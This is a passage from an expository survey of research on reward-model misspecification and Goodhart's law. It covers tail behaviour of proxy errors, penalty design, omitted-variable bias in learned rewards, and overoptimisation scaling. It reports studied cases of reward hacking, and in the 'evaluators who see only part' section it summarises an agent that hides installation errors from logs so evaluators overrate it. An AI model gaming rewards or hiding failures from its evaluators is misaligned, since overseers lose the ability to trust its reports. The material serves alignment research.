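As t grows, the average proxy score rises without limit while the KL divergence approaches 0. True utility stays at its starting value of 0 because the policy selects outputs only for their error. The policy almost always behaves like the reference model, but very rarely produces an output with an extremely high proxy score. No penalty on KL divergence, however large, prevents this.

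This is not harm by the starting-state threshold, since true utility does not fall. It is a failure to prevent harm if the reference model already causes some that the training was meant to remove. The theorem also proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to raise both the score and the KL divergence, which leaves room for true utility to grow.

They are more worried about developers who hold KL divergence at a fixed target. In their toy model, an AI can adjust the quality of its answers, how often they contain extreme errors, and how extreme those errors are. Once the score is already large, the AI benefits from making the rare errors more extreme, and giving up quality frees more KL divergence for this than making the errors rarer would. They expect average true utility to end up near its starting value.

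Similar results hold for a filter that accepts only outputs with U above a threshold. As the threshold rises, expected true utility grows without limit if the errors are independent and have light enough tails, but returns to its starting value if the tails are heavy enough. A strict filter can therefore be useless even if nobody trains the system to raise its score.

A bounded reward prevents the problem of heavy tails but can introduce another. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent's profits are heavy-tailed, so clipping its reward would remove its incentive to take huge gains and losses into account.

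### What the tails of real reward models look like

To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

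Random sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so they also used an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. A policy that used the best sequence found 1% of the time, and otherwise matched Llama's average score, would have a KL divergence of about 13.35 but raise the average score by only about 0.02. The policies in the table above gain far more score for their KL divergence.

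This is decent evidence against heavy tails in two fairly small models, but the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that their theorem implies light-tailed, independent errors do not cause overoptimisation, yet other researchers had already measured it in small reward models. They favour the explanation that the errors are not independent of true utility.

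### When the error depends on what was left out

Kwa and colleagues show that a small dependence between the error and true utility can break the guarantee. Let true utility V be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with variance 4, and otherwise there is no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. But a very high score is much more likely to come from a mediocre output with a large error than from an excellent output, so average true utility levels off as the score threshold rises. They give its limit as 0, but it is actually 1, because mediocre outputs with V near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach the same score, and that advantage grows with the threshold. The gain is bounded in either case.

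An incomplete reward always has dependent errors. Suppose true utility is the sum of a counted feature and an omitted one, and the proxy is the counted feature alone. The error is then minus the omitted feature, which is part of true utility. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study this kind of dependence. They write the proxy as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ and select outputs whose proxy score exceeds m. If both are normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, and a is larger than b, then for large m

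E[G | proxy > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Suppose the counted and omitted features each have variance 1. If they are unrelated, the formula gives m. Selection leaves the omitted feature at its average, so the whole gain in the proxy is real. If their covariance is −0.4, because outputs with more of one tend to have less of the other, the formula gives 0.6m. The real gain is then 40% smaller than the gain in the proxy, but more optimisation still helps.

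If the variables are normally distributed, a proxy that helps at first keeps helping as optimisation increases. A later decline in the outcome requires something that normal distributions lack, such as the faces of a polytope, heavy tails, or a relation between features that changes at the extremes. An airline that has never cut inspections below a safe level has no data on what would happen if it did.

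Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four outcomes of heavy selection on a proxy. They build on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), which separates a weak form of Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful.

| Outcome | Proxy and goal among the selected outputs | Expected value of the goal |
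|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stay correlated | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Correlation falls to 0 | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below its maximum by some margin |
| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum |

In the normal case, the selected outputs keep improving as a group as optimisation increases, although their scores are too similar to help much in telling which of them is better. A developer who monitored only the correlation between score and quality among top-scoring outputs would therefore raise a false alarm.

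Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a strong case. The goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is small. For one choice of parameters, selecting scores above a large m reduces the expected goal to roughly 1/m², so selecting scores above 100 lowers it from 1 to about 0.0001, which is harm by the starting-state threshold. In this family, lighter tails make the goal fall faster, because a discrepancy of a given size then implies a smaller goal. Tail thickness alone therefore does not determine how dangerous a proxy is.

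### Staying where the proxy is known to work

*Correlated Proxies* assumes only that the proxy is correlated with the true reward under the base policy, with correlation r, and makes no assumption about tails. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy, whose true reward is the starting-state threshold for harm.

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward over the base policy:

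(gain in true reward) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ (gain in proxy reward) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

Here σ_true and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The χ² divergence in the last term measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. For each state and action, take the ratio of its frequency under the new policy to its frequency under the base policy. The divergence is the average of this ratio under the new policy, minus 1. The new policy must not do anything that the base policy never does.

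Suppose r is 0.8. A policy that gains one standard deviation of proxy reward with a χ² of 1 is certain to gain at least 0.5 standard deviations of true reward. If the same gain requires a χ² of 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so harm is possible. The designer needs a reasonable estimate of r but doesn't need to know which feature the proxy omits.

The bound suggests maximising the proxy reward minus a penalty on √χ². The usual penalty uses the KL divergence between action probabilities, whereas this one uses the χ² divergence between occupancy measures, which are visit counts rescaled to add up to 1. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy overweights the price of insulin. A policy that gives only slightly less insulin at each step has almost the same action probabilities as the base policy, but over time glucose moves far outside the healthy range. The occupancy measure includes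 glucose levels, so a penalty on it grows when this happens. *Correlated Proxies* proves that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can provide a general lower bound of this kind.

Second, χ² penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. In the heavy-tailed example, as the threshold rises from 100 to a million, KL divergence falls from 0.23 to 0.0005, but χ² rises from about 570 to about 230 million. Making enormous errors very rarely therefore doesn't keep the χ² penalty small in that example.

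The experiments covered five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher (less negative) is better.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
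| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

All five proxies did harm without a penalty, but none did with the χ² penalty. The penalised policies' improvement on the base policy was large in three settings. For the language model, the last two columns differ only in the divergence used, because a chatbot that gives a single reply has no later states to reach. The "true reward" in that setting is a larger reward model.

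The pandemic proxy is the clearest case of omission because it leaves out the political cost of lockdowns. The penalty prevented harm, but the result was still far below the −2.65 achieved by training on the true reward. Staying near the base policy keeps the omitted feature near its old level, so it improves little. The figures also somewhat overstate how well every penalty works, because they use each penalty's best strength in tests that measured true reward. A designer who can't measure true reward would have to choose the strength in advance, though the χ² and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

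### Errors that training passes over

The amount of optimisation needed before an error matters also depends on the training method. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient, the family of methods that developers commonly use to train language models by reinforcement learning. In their simplified model, each output y has a logit, a number that determines its probability, and a set of numerical features φ(y). If no two outputs share features and all feature vectors have length 1, the logit changes at the rate

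π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) its proxy score and V the current average proxy score. An output that scores below the average therefore loses ground. Training never lowers V in this model, so an output that starts below the average stays below it.

Suppose a proxy reward omits honesty and gives a dishonest reply a score of 0.3 when it deserves −0.5. If the model's replies score 0.5 on average, the dishonest reply still loses probability, so the error is harmless. If the proxy gave it 0.7 instead, the reply would gain probability until the average passed 0.7. Replies that score below average tend to lose probability, but this isn't guaranteed when outputs share features, because reinforcing a high-scoring reply can also make a similar dishonest one more likely.

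Errors on very improbable outputs are also nearly harmless, because the factor π(y) makes their effect tiny. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the proxy then gives almost the same policy as training on the true reward. But the theorem applies only if the initial probability of these outputs is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time, so an error that is safe to ignore in a short run may matter in a longer one. If the feature vectors have length 1, increasing the training time from one unit to two makes the limit about 22,000 times smaller.

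This helps explain why training might miss the policies in the heavy-tailed example, which depend on making extremely rare outputs more common. It doesn't rule those policies out, because Shang and colleagues assume that all scores lie between −1 and 1, and heavy tails require very large scores.

Some errors in the reward speed up learning. If a mediocre output is much more probable than the best one, training on the true reward first concentrates on the mediocre output and can stall there for an arbitrarily long time. Wrongly giving the mediocre output a very low score avoids this delay. Giving a bad output a mediocre score can do damage in the same way, even if the best output still scores higher, because training may stall around the bad one. If the proxy leaves out a harm, the length of the stall matters as much as the final policy, because developers may stop training before the stall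 ends.

The model has a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a neural network. Shang and colleagues tested its implications on real language models. In one test, they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. In other cases the opposite happened, so they do not recommend one scheme for every task.

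They also trained four language models with 13 different reward models and used a separate reward model to stand in for true utility. The usual measure of a reward model's quality is how often it ranks the better output first. They changed this measure to ignore ranking mistakes on outputs that score below the language model's average. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true utility better than the old one, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

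## What a learned reward model does with features it was not given

In most of the cases so far, a person wrote the proxy by hand, and an omitted feature had no effect on the score. In a reward model fitted to human judgements, an omitted feature can affect the score, because people's judgements depend on that feature and the fitting procedure attributes its effect to whatever inputs varied with it in the data. The model can therefore penalise or reward a harm for which it has no input. Harm still means an outcome worse than the starting state unless the text names another threshold.

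### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose a courier company trains software to drive its vans. True utility depends on the number of parcels delivered per hour, x₁, and the number of near misses per hour, x₂:

U = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

Supervisors who know both numbers score a large sample of past shifts. The company's data contain only the parcels, so it fits a reward model of the form b·x₁. On those shifts, near misses rose with parcels at a rate g, so that x₂ = g·x₁ + e, where e is variation unrelated to x₁. Substituting this into true utility gives

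U = (w₁ + w₂·g)·x₁ + w₂·e

Since x₁ carries no information about e, the weight that fits the scores best is b = w₁ + w₂·g. Statisticians call the extra term, w₂·g, omitted-variable bias.

Suppose each parcel adds 1 to true utility and each near miss subtracts 2, so w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2. If the vans had 0.4 near misses for each extra parcel, the fitted weight on parcels is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the software scores higher by delivering more. If they had 0.6, the weight is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the software scores higher by delivering less. A fleet that starts with 10 parcels and 6 near misses an hour has a true utility of −2. Software trained on the second reward model slows the vans down until they stop, which raises true utility to 0 but leaves the company with no deliveries. The reward prevents the harm without a term for near misses because parcels stand in for them.

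The cleaning robot whose mop always did the bedroom and the kitchen in one run is a special case of the formula, with g = 1 and no other variation. Each room was worth 1, so the right weight on the bedroom, when it was the model's only feature, was 1 + 1·1 = 2. If g is 0, the fitted weight is w₁, and the model ignores the missing feature.

Learning from comparisons gives a similar result. If supervisors choose between two shifts with log odds equal to the difference in true utility, the formula applies to the differences between shifts. The leftover variation w₂·e then looks like inconsistency in the labels and shrinks the fitted weight. If the difference in e between two shifts has a standard deviation of 1, the weight shrinks by roughly 40% but keeps its sign.

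The fitted weight is right as long as near misses keep following parcels at the old rate, but not once the software can change near misses separately. Suppose the fitted weight is 0.2 and the software finds it can deliver faster by running red lights, causing 0.9 near misses per extra parcel. Each extra parcel adds 0.2 to the proxy score and lowers true utility by 0.8. If the weight is −0.2, empty vans that race around town and cause 6 near misses an hour get the same score as parked vans, although their true utility is −12. The reward gives the software no reason to race the vans, but it would favor racing if that brought even a tiny gain in anything else it counts. The software also could not earn credit for learning to deliver parcels safely, because the model would still deduct 0.2 for each one.

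### Features that people saw and the model did not

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran an experiment that resembles the courier example. They generated preference labels for simulated robots from a known true reward, so they could check what the fitted reward got wrong. In one task, a robot arm had to feed a person with a spoon. The labels depended on what happened to the food, but in one version the reward model had no input describing the food.

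Policies trained on that reward model succeeded in 4% of attempts, against 97% when the model had all the relevant inputs. The task could be done without the missing information, since a policy trained on the true reward with the same limited observations succeeded 99% of the time. The reward model had put extra weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, and some weight on a joint angle and on two components of the action that have no bearing on the true reward. The arm brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. This is what the formula predicts if successful feeding usually went with a spoon near the mouth, but it is not a direct test of the formula, because Tien and colleagues inferred the weights from the model's gradients. The size of the effect is less certain, because the learned reward reached only 60% on this task in their main comparison, which also gave the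 model all the relevant inputs.

A reward model can also rely on the wrong feature when no relevant feature is missing. Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, meaning that the model depends on something that merely accompanied the real cause. In their main feeding comparison, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training examples, so the reward model learned to favour a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth. That difference keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot arm moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In a target-reaching task, the inputs included joint angles and speeds that do not affect the true reward, and performance improved almost in proportion to how many of them the experimenters removed.

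This problem is old and also occurs outside reward models. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the example of a video game in which the coin was always on the right, so agents trained with a correct reward could learn to run right instead of fetching the coin.

To supply the missing causal information, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trains a reward model on people's preferences and their reasons for them, such as "avoids collisions", so that the model scores behaviour by features that match the reason. Under changed conditions, the learned reward was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives. The method should help more with features that people can name than with those that influence their choices without their noticing.

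### Raters who differ in ways the model cannot represent

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects people's judgements but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is an example, since developers usually pool everyone's comparisons.

They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and learns from users' preferences. Some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 3.2 units. But if each user picks the answer they prefer, the answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model scores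 it about 1.4 lower than the answer without it. A chatbot trained hard on this score stops mentioning the grant, which leaves users 3.2 units worse off on average.

Omitting income is only part of the problem here. The comparisons record which answer users preferred but not by how much. If users had given numerical ratings instead, a least-squares fit would have recovered the average of 3.2 without data on anyone's income.

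Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair equally likely to be compared, a reward model ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another option. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average utility, and they prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone. The two rankings agree if the hidden variation has the same distribution for every option and is reasonably well behaved, as with normally distributed noise. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because the variation is concentrated on one option.

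Borda count can also make a model more cautious than average utility would. In one synthetic test, options have values a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option is worth a for certain. From 0.8 up, a hidden coin flip makes it worth either 2a or nothing, which is still a on average. The best option on average is therefore a = 1, but its Borda count is only 0.55, because it loses to nearly everything when the coin flip makes it worth nothing. Options below 0.8 have a Borda count of a + 0.1, so even an option worth 0.5 for certain ranks above a = 1. The fitted scores closely matched these counts. A designer who wants the highest average would call this ranking a mistake, but one who wants to avoid outcomes worth nothing might prefer it.

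They then looked for hidden context in a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters chose the more helpful reply for half of the comparisons and the more harmless one for the other half. A reward model trained on both halves has no input indicating which criterion applied. They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to give a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

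| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is much safer than the helpfulness model, but it still favours a quarter of the harmful answers, because an answer's helpfulness can outweigh its harmfulness in the pooled score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that predict a spread of scores for each reply instead of a single number. The inputs explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The drop shows that something is missing, but not what it is. Scoring each reply by the low end of its spread cut the share of favoured harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% in one version, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This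 worked because the raters' criteria conflicted. If all raters overlook the same feature, the omission causes no disagreement in their labels, so the spread cannot reflect it.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Sometimes the people who give the feedback don't know the feature's value either, so their labels reflect what they believe about it. If the courier company's supervisors know the number of parcels but can only guess at near misses, the fitted weight on parcels is w₁ + w₂·ĝ, where ĝ is their estimate of near misses per parcel. More labels bring the model closer to that estimate, which may differ from the real rate.

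Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this case for reinforcement learning from human feedback in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The AI has access to the full state of its environment, while the evaluator has only observations, such as a log, and a belief about what happened given those observations. The paper defines the apparent return of a course of events as the true return averaged over that belief. If each state always produces the same observation, training with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest apparent return.

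Their main example is an agent that installs software and can redirect error messages so they never reach the log. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and that a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −8, and no attempt 0. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent redirects error messages.

- Installing with normal logging has a true value of (6 − 4)/2 = 1.
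- Installing with errors hidden has a true value of (6 − 8)/2 = −1.

When the log doesn't mention the software, the user assigns probability p to the agent having hidden a failure and 1 − p to it having made no attempt. Hiding errors therefore has an apparent value of (6 − 8p)/2 = 3 − 4p, which is above 1 whenever p is below 0.5. With p = 0.25, hiding errors appears to be worth 2 but actually leaves the user worse off than if the agent had made no attempt.

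The belief may have been accurate before training. Perhaps one silent log in four did come from a hidden failure. As in the courier example, training then changes the behaviour that the rate was based on. Every silent log now comes from a hidden failure, but the feedback still reflects the old rate. Lang and colleagues point out that apparent and true values would agree if the user knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it.

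They distinguish two ways in which the trained policy can go wrong, each defined relative to a policy that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the evaluator overestimates the policy's results by more on average, and its apparent return is higher.
- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates the policy's results by less on average, but its true return is lower.

Theorem 4.5 of Lang and colleagues compares a policy that only looks best to evaluators with one that is best but doesn't look it. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. In their example of overjustification, an installer prints nothing when it succeeds. If the user is too quick to assume that silence means the agent skipped the task, training favours a long, cluttered log that the user would rather not have. The theorem does not determine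 how large the loss is, and it assumes unlimited data and evaluators whose choices follow a simple formula, which they regard as optimistic.

In small simulations of the two installation tasks, behaviour in the first switched exactly where the theory predicted, and behaviour in the second did so in all but four settings. The team then gave the learning procedure a correct model of the user's beliefs. In three of four test cases where ordinary training chose a worse policy, this correction produced the best one. In the fourth, the feedback lacked the necessary information because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Comparisons can therefore determine only the average value of those two outcomes, weighted by the user's belief. A reward that gives enormous credit for success with errors suppressed fits the feedback perfectly.

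Modelling people's beliefs is hard outside toy cases, because beliefs differ between people and nobody has beliefs about every detail of a complex environment. The setting is becoming more common as agents carry out longer tasks. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) also starts from the premise that evaluators may lack the time to assess everything an agent did.

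### Why a small error on the training data is not enough

The courier example also shows why accuracy on held-out labels is a limited test of a reward model. If every past shift had had exactly 0.4 near misses per parcel, a reward model with a weight of 0.2 on parcels would have no error on the training data or on any held-out shift. If software then delivers 100 more parcels at 0.9 near misses each, the proxy score rises by 20 while true utility falls by 80. Collecting more shifts like the past ones would not have revealed the problem.

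A reward model with a small average error can also be badly wrong on some outputs. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and the model is exact on 99% of the reference policy's outputs but gives a score of 1 to the other 1%, which are worth 0. Its average error is 0.01. A policy that produces only the misjudged outputs gets a perfect score, but its outputs are worth 0. Training that produces this policy makes those outputs 100 times more common, which is a KL divergence of about 4.6 from the reference policy. How dangerous an average error is therefore depends on how far training can move the policy from the reference.

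*RIME* (2024) proves that if a reward model's average error is at most δ on the states and actions that a policy itself visits, the resulting estimates of the value of that policy's actions are off by at most δ/(1 − γ) on average, where γ is the discount factor applied to future rewards. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 1. But the training data can be used to measure the error only on the behaviour that produced them, and the policy that the bound needs to cover does not exist until training ends.

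Tien and colleagues' results show how wide the gap can be. They trained each reward model in their main comparison on 52,326 preferences and tested it on 1,770 held-out ones.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out preferences | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

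In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one, so weak reinforcement learning does not explain the failures. In the reaching task, the bad policy scored 45.0 and the good one 3.4. The arm had learned to fold up and spin very fast. Higher speeds were slightly correlated with higher reward in the training data, and spinning took the speed far beyond anything in that data.

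Higher validation accuracy did not reliably lead to better behaviour either. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the labels, some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data. They also measured how far the learned rewards were from the true reward. On the behaviour in the training data, models trained on noisy labels were closer to the true reward than models trained on clean ones, but they were further from it on the behaviour that reinforcement learning produced.

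These networks were small and, unlike language models, the robots did not start from a competent reference policy, so the success rates are probably a poor guide to current chatbots. But Shang and colleagues found low correlations for language models, which shows that the accuracy test is weak there too.

### Splitting the reward into a true and a spurious part

The economist Joshua Gans gives a compact model of what happens when training optimises such a reward. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the learned reward for a reply as

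r = α·q + (1 − α)·s

where q is the probability that the reply is acceptable, s is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward, and α measures how well the reward is aligned. As before, training with penalty weight β multiplies each reply's probability by e^(r/β) and rescales.

Gans illustrates this with three possible replies and α = 0.6. He calls it a two-point example in the main text, but the third reply is the important one.

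| Reply | Probability before training | Acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Learned reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the reward has a correlation of about 0.88 with acceptability and ranks the better reply first in about 92% of the pairs of different replies that the reference policy would produce. But it gives its highest score to C, the worst reply. Gans proves that average acceptability falls from 0.743 to 0.4 as β approaches 0. Calculating acceptability at the values of β in between shows that moderate training helps.

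| Penalty weight β | Share of reply C | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.4 |

Training first moves probability from B to A, because the reward separates those two clearly. It moves probability from A to C much more slowly, since their rewards differ by only 0.02. Harm begins when β falls below about 0.008.

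The decomposition alone assumes very little, because for any reward and any α below 1, one can choose s so that the equation holds. The effect of stronger training depends on how s varies with q. If the two were independent under the reference policy, stronger training would always raise average acceptability, as in Kwa and colleagues' example with normal errors. But in the example, s is largest for the worst reply. Gans also warns that the relation between q and s can differ between the preference data and deployment. The reward in the courier example fails in that way, even though it was perfect on the data.

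### Which features current reward models get wrong

Length is the best-documented stand-in for features a reward model was not given. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) treated the length of a reply as a confounder in language-model rewards, a variable that distorts what the model learns about people's real preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models used as judges, and found that they preferred structured replies 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. People may like structure too, so preferring it is not necessarily an error, but the study also traced such biases to the data used to train popular reward models.

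In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and found that biases related to length, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. They also found new biases related to the styles of particular language models and to the order of the answers. A simple correction inside the model reduced some of these biases but not others. It needed few labelled examples and did not lower the model's general quality.

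Most of this research concerns features that a reward model counts but should not. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters, number of paragraphs, word overlap between question and answer, exclamation marks and bold text. *BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts the weights of a reward model's final layer for a list of attributes chosen in advance, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) aims for a reward that doesn't change when attributes like these do. An attribute that nobody thought to list stays in the reward. The lists also show only indirectly which features the models fail to measure. A model that rewards confidence, for example, probably does so because it doesn't measure correctness well enough, and confident answers were more often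 correct in its data.

Removing a stand-in also doesn't restore the feature it stood for. If length has no value in itself but longer replies tend to be more complete, deleting the weight on length removes both the incentive to pad and the credit that completeness was getting. The courier company could cause harm with this kind of correction. Because there are 0.6 near misses per parcel, its fitted weight of −0.2 is a biased estimate of a parcel's own value, and an ideal correction would replace it with 1. The software would then deliver as many parcels as it could, and each one would lower true utility by 0.2 if near misses continued at the same rate. For the correction to be safe, the company also has to measure near misses.

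## Experiments that optimise incomplete reward models

To find out whether optimising an incomplete reward does harm, researchers need a second measure that is closer to true utility than the reward. In a simulation they can define that measure directly. For language models they usually rely on a larger or stronger model, which is also incomplete.

Harm here still means an outcome worse than the starting state, which for a trained system is the model before training on the proxy. Many experiments report a weaker result, that quality fell from its peak during training.

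### Nine hand-built rewards

Pan and colleagues trained agents on their nine flawed rewards, using neural networks of different sizes. Depending on the simulation, the largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. True reward fell in five settings, and in four of them it fell suddenly at a particular network size.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Type of flaw | True reward as networks grew |
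|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Counts acceleration too little | Wrong weight | No fall |
| Traffic | Counts lane changes too little | Wrong weight | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Stand-in | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Omission | Sudden fall |
| Epidemic | Counts health too little | Wrong weight | No fall |
| Epidemic | Leaves out political cost | Omission | Sudden fall |
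| Atari game | Counts smooth movement too little | Wrong weight | No fall |
| Atari game | Rewards survival without shooting, not points | Stand-in | No fall |
| Blood glucose | Leaves out the cost of treatment | Omission | Fall, but not sudden |

In the epidemic simulation, the agent can tighten or loosen social-distancing rules each day. Its proxy measures infections and the severity of the rules. Larger networks learned to impose strict rules earlier than smaller ones did, which kept both intensive-care use and the average severity of the rules low. This policy is better on everything the proxy measures. But people live under strict rules before they see signs of an outbreak, and Pan and colleagues point out that this may cause unrest.

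In the glucose experiment, the proxy reward measures the patient's risk of a dangerous blood-sugar episode, and larger networks lowered that risk by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined true utility as the total cost to the patient, with an emergency visit costing $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32. The larger networks did worse by that measure, so they must have given more than about 4,200 extra units of insulin for each visit they prevented. For a patient who doesn't pay for insulin, the same reward might leave out nothing important.

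In one Atari setting, the flaw in the proxy reward did no damage. The true reward was the game score, which a player raises by destroying enemies, but the proxy rewarded staying alive and penalised shooting. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, so they collected points for passing checkpoints. Some agents did find a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level, where it survives without shooting.

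The count of five out of nine also depends on what qualifies as a failure. To build a test for detecting bad policies, Pan and colleagues labelled 74 trained policies from the traffic and epidemic simulations as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards within each setting, leaving out ambiguous cases. The test's four traffic settings appear to be the same as those in the table. If so, either 7 of 10 or 9 of 12 policies were problematic in the traffic setting where true reward did not fall with network size. "No fall" means only that larger networks did no worse than smaller ones.

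The same labels allow a rough comparison between types of flaw. In the two settings where the proxy left something out, 15 of 29 policies were problematic, compared with 23 of 45 in the three settings where it had a wrong weight or a stand-in. Both shares are about half, so these data give no reason to think that omission is worse than other flaws.

Pan and colleagues also found that the proxies that failed usually had a strong positive correlation with the true reward across repeated runs of a single policy. The correlation was weaker for fully trained policies than for policies from the first 1% of training, but still high. The only negative correlation came from the merging task in which average speed replaced commute time. A designer who checked only the correlation would have approved most of the proxies that failed.

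### A large reward model in place of people

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of optimisation, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. This "gold model" was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues, and they treated its scores as the truth. They generated 100,000 pairs of replies and marked the reply with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They then fitted smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these comparisons and optimised language models against the proxies.

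They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. In the latter, the language model writes n replies to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Nothing in the language model changes, and the KL divergence from its ordinary behaviour is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 1,000 replies gives a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats (units based on natural logarithms), and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

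With d = √KL, the gold score relative to the starting model followed two simple curves:

- best-of-n: R = d · (α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In both cases the gold score first rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps increasing. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

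The formulas also predict where harm would begin. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at the best of 100 replies, the gold score falls below its starting level only at the best of about five million. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. A technical post by OpenAI from the time of GPT-3 reports that, in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. On the fitted curve, such a run would do harm only after about 74 nats. Both curves keep falling without limit, which fits the claim that harm comes in the limit, but nobody had tested them that far.

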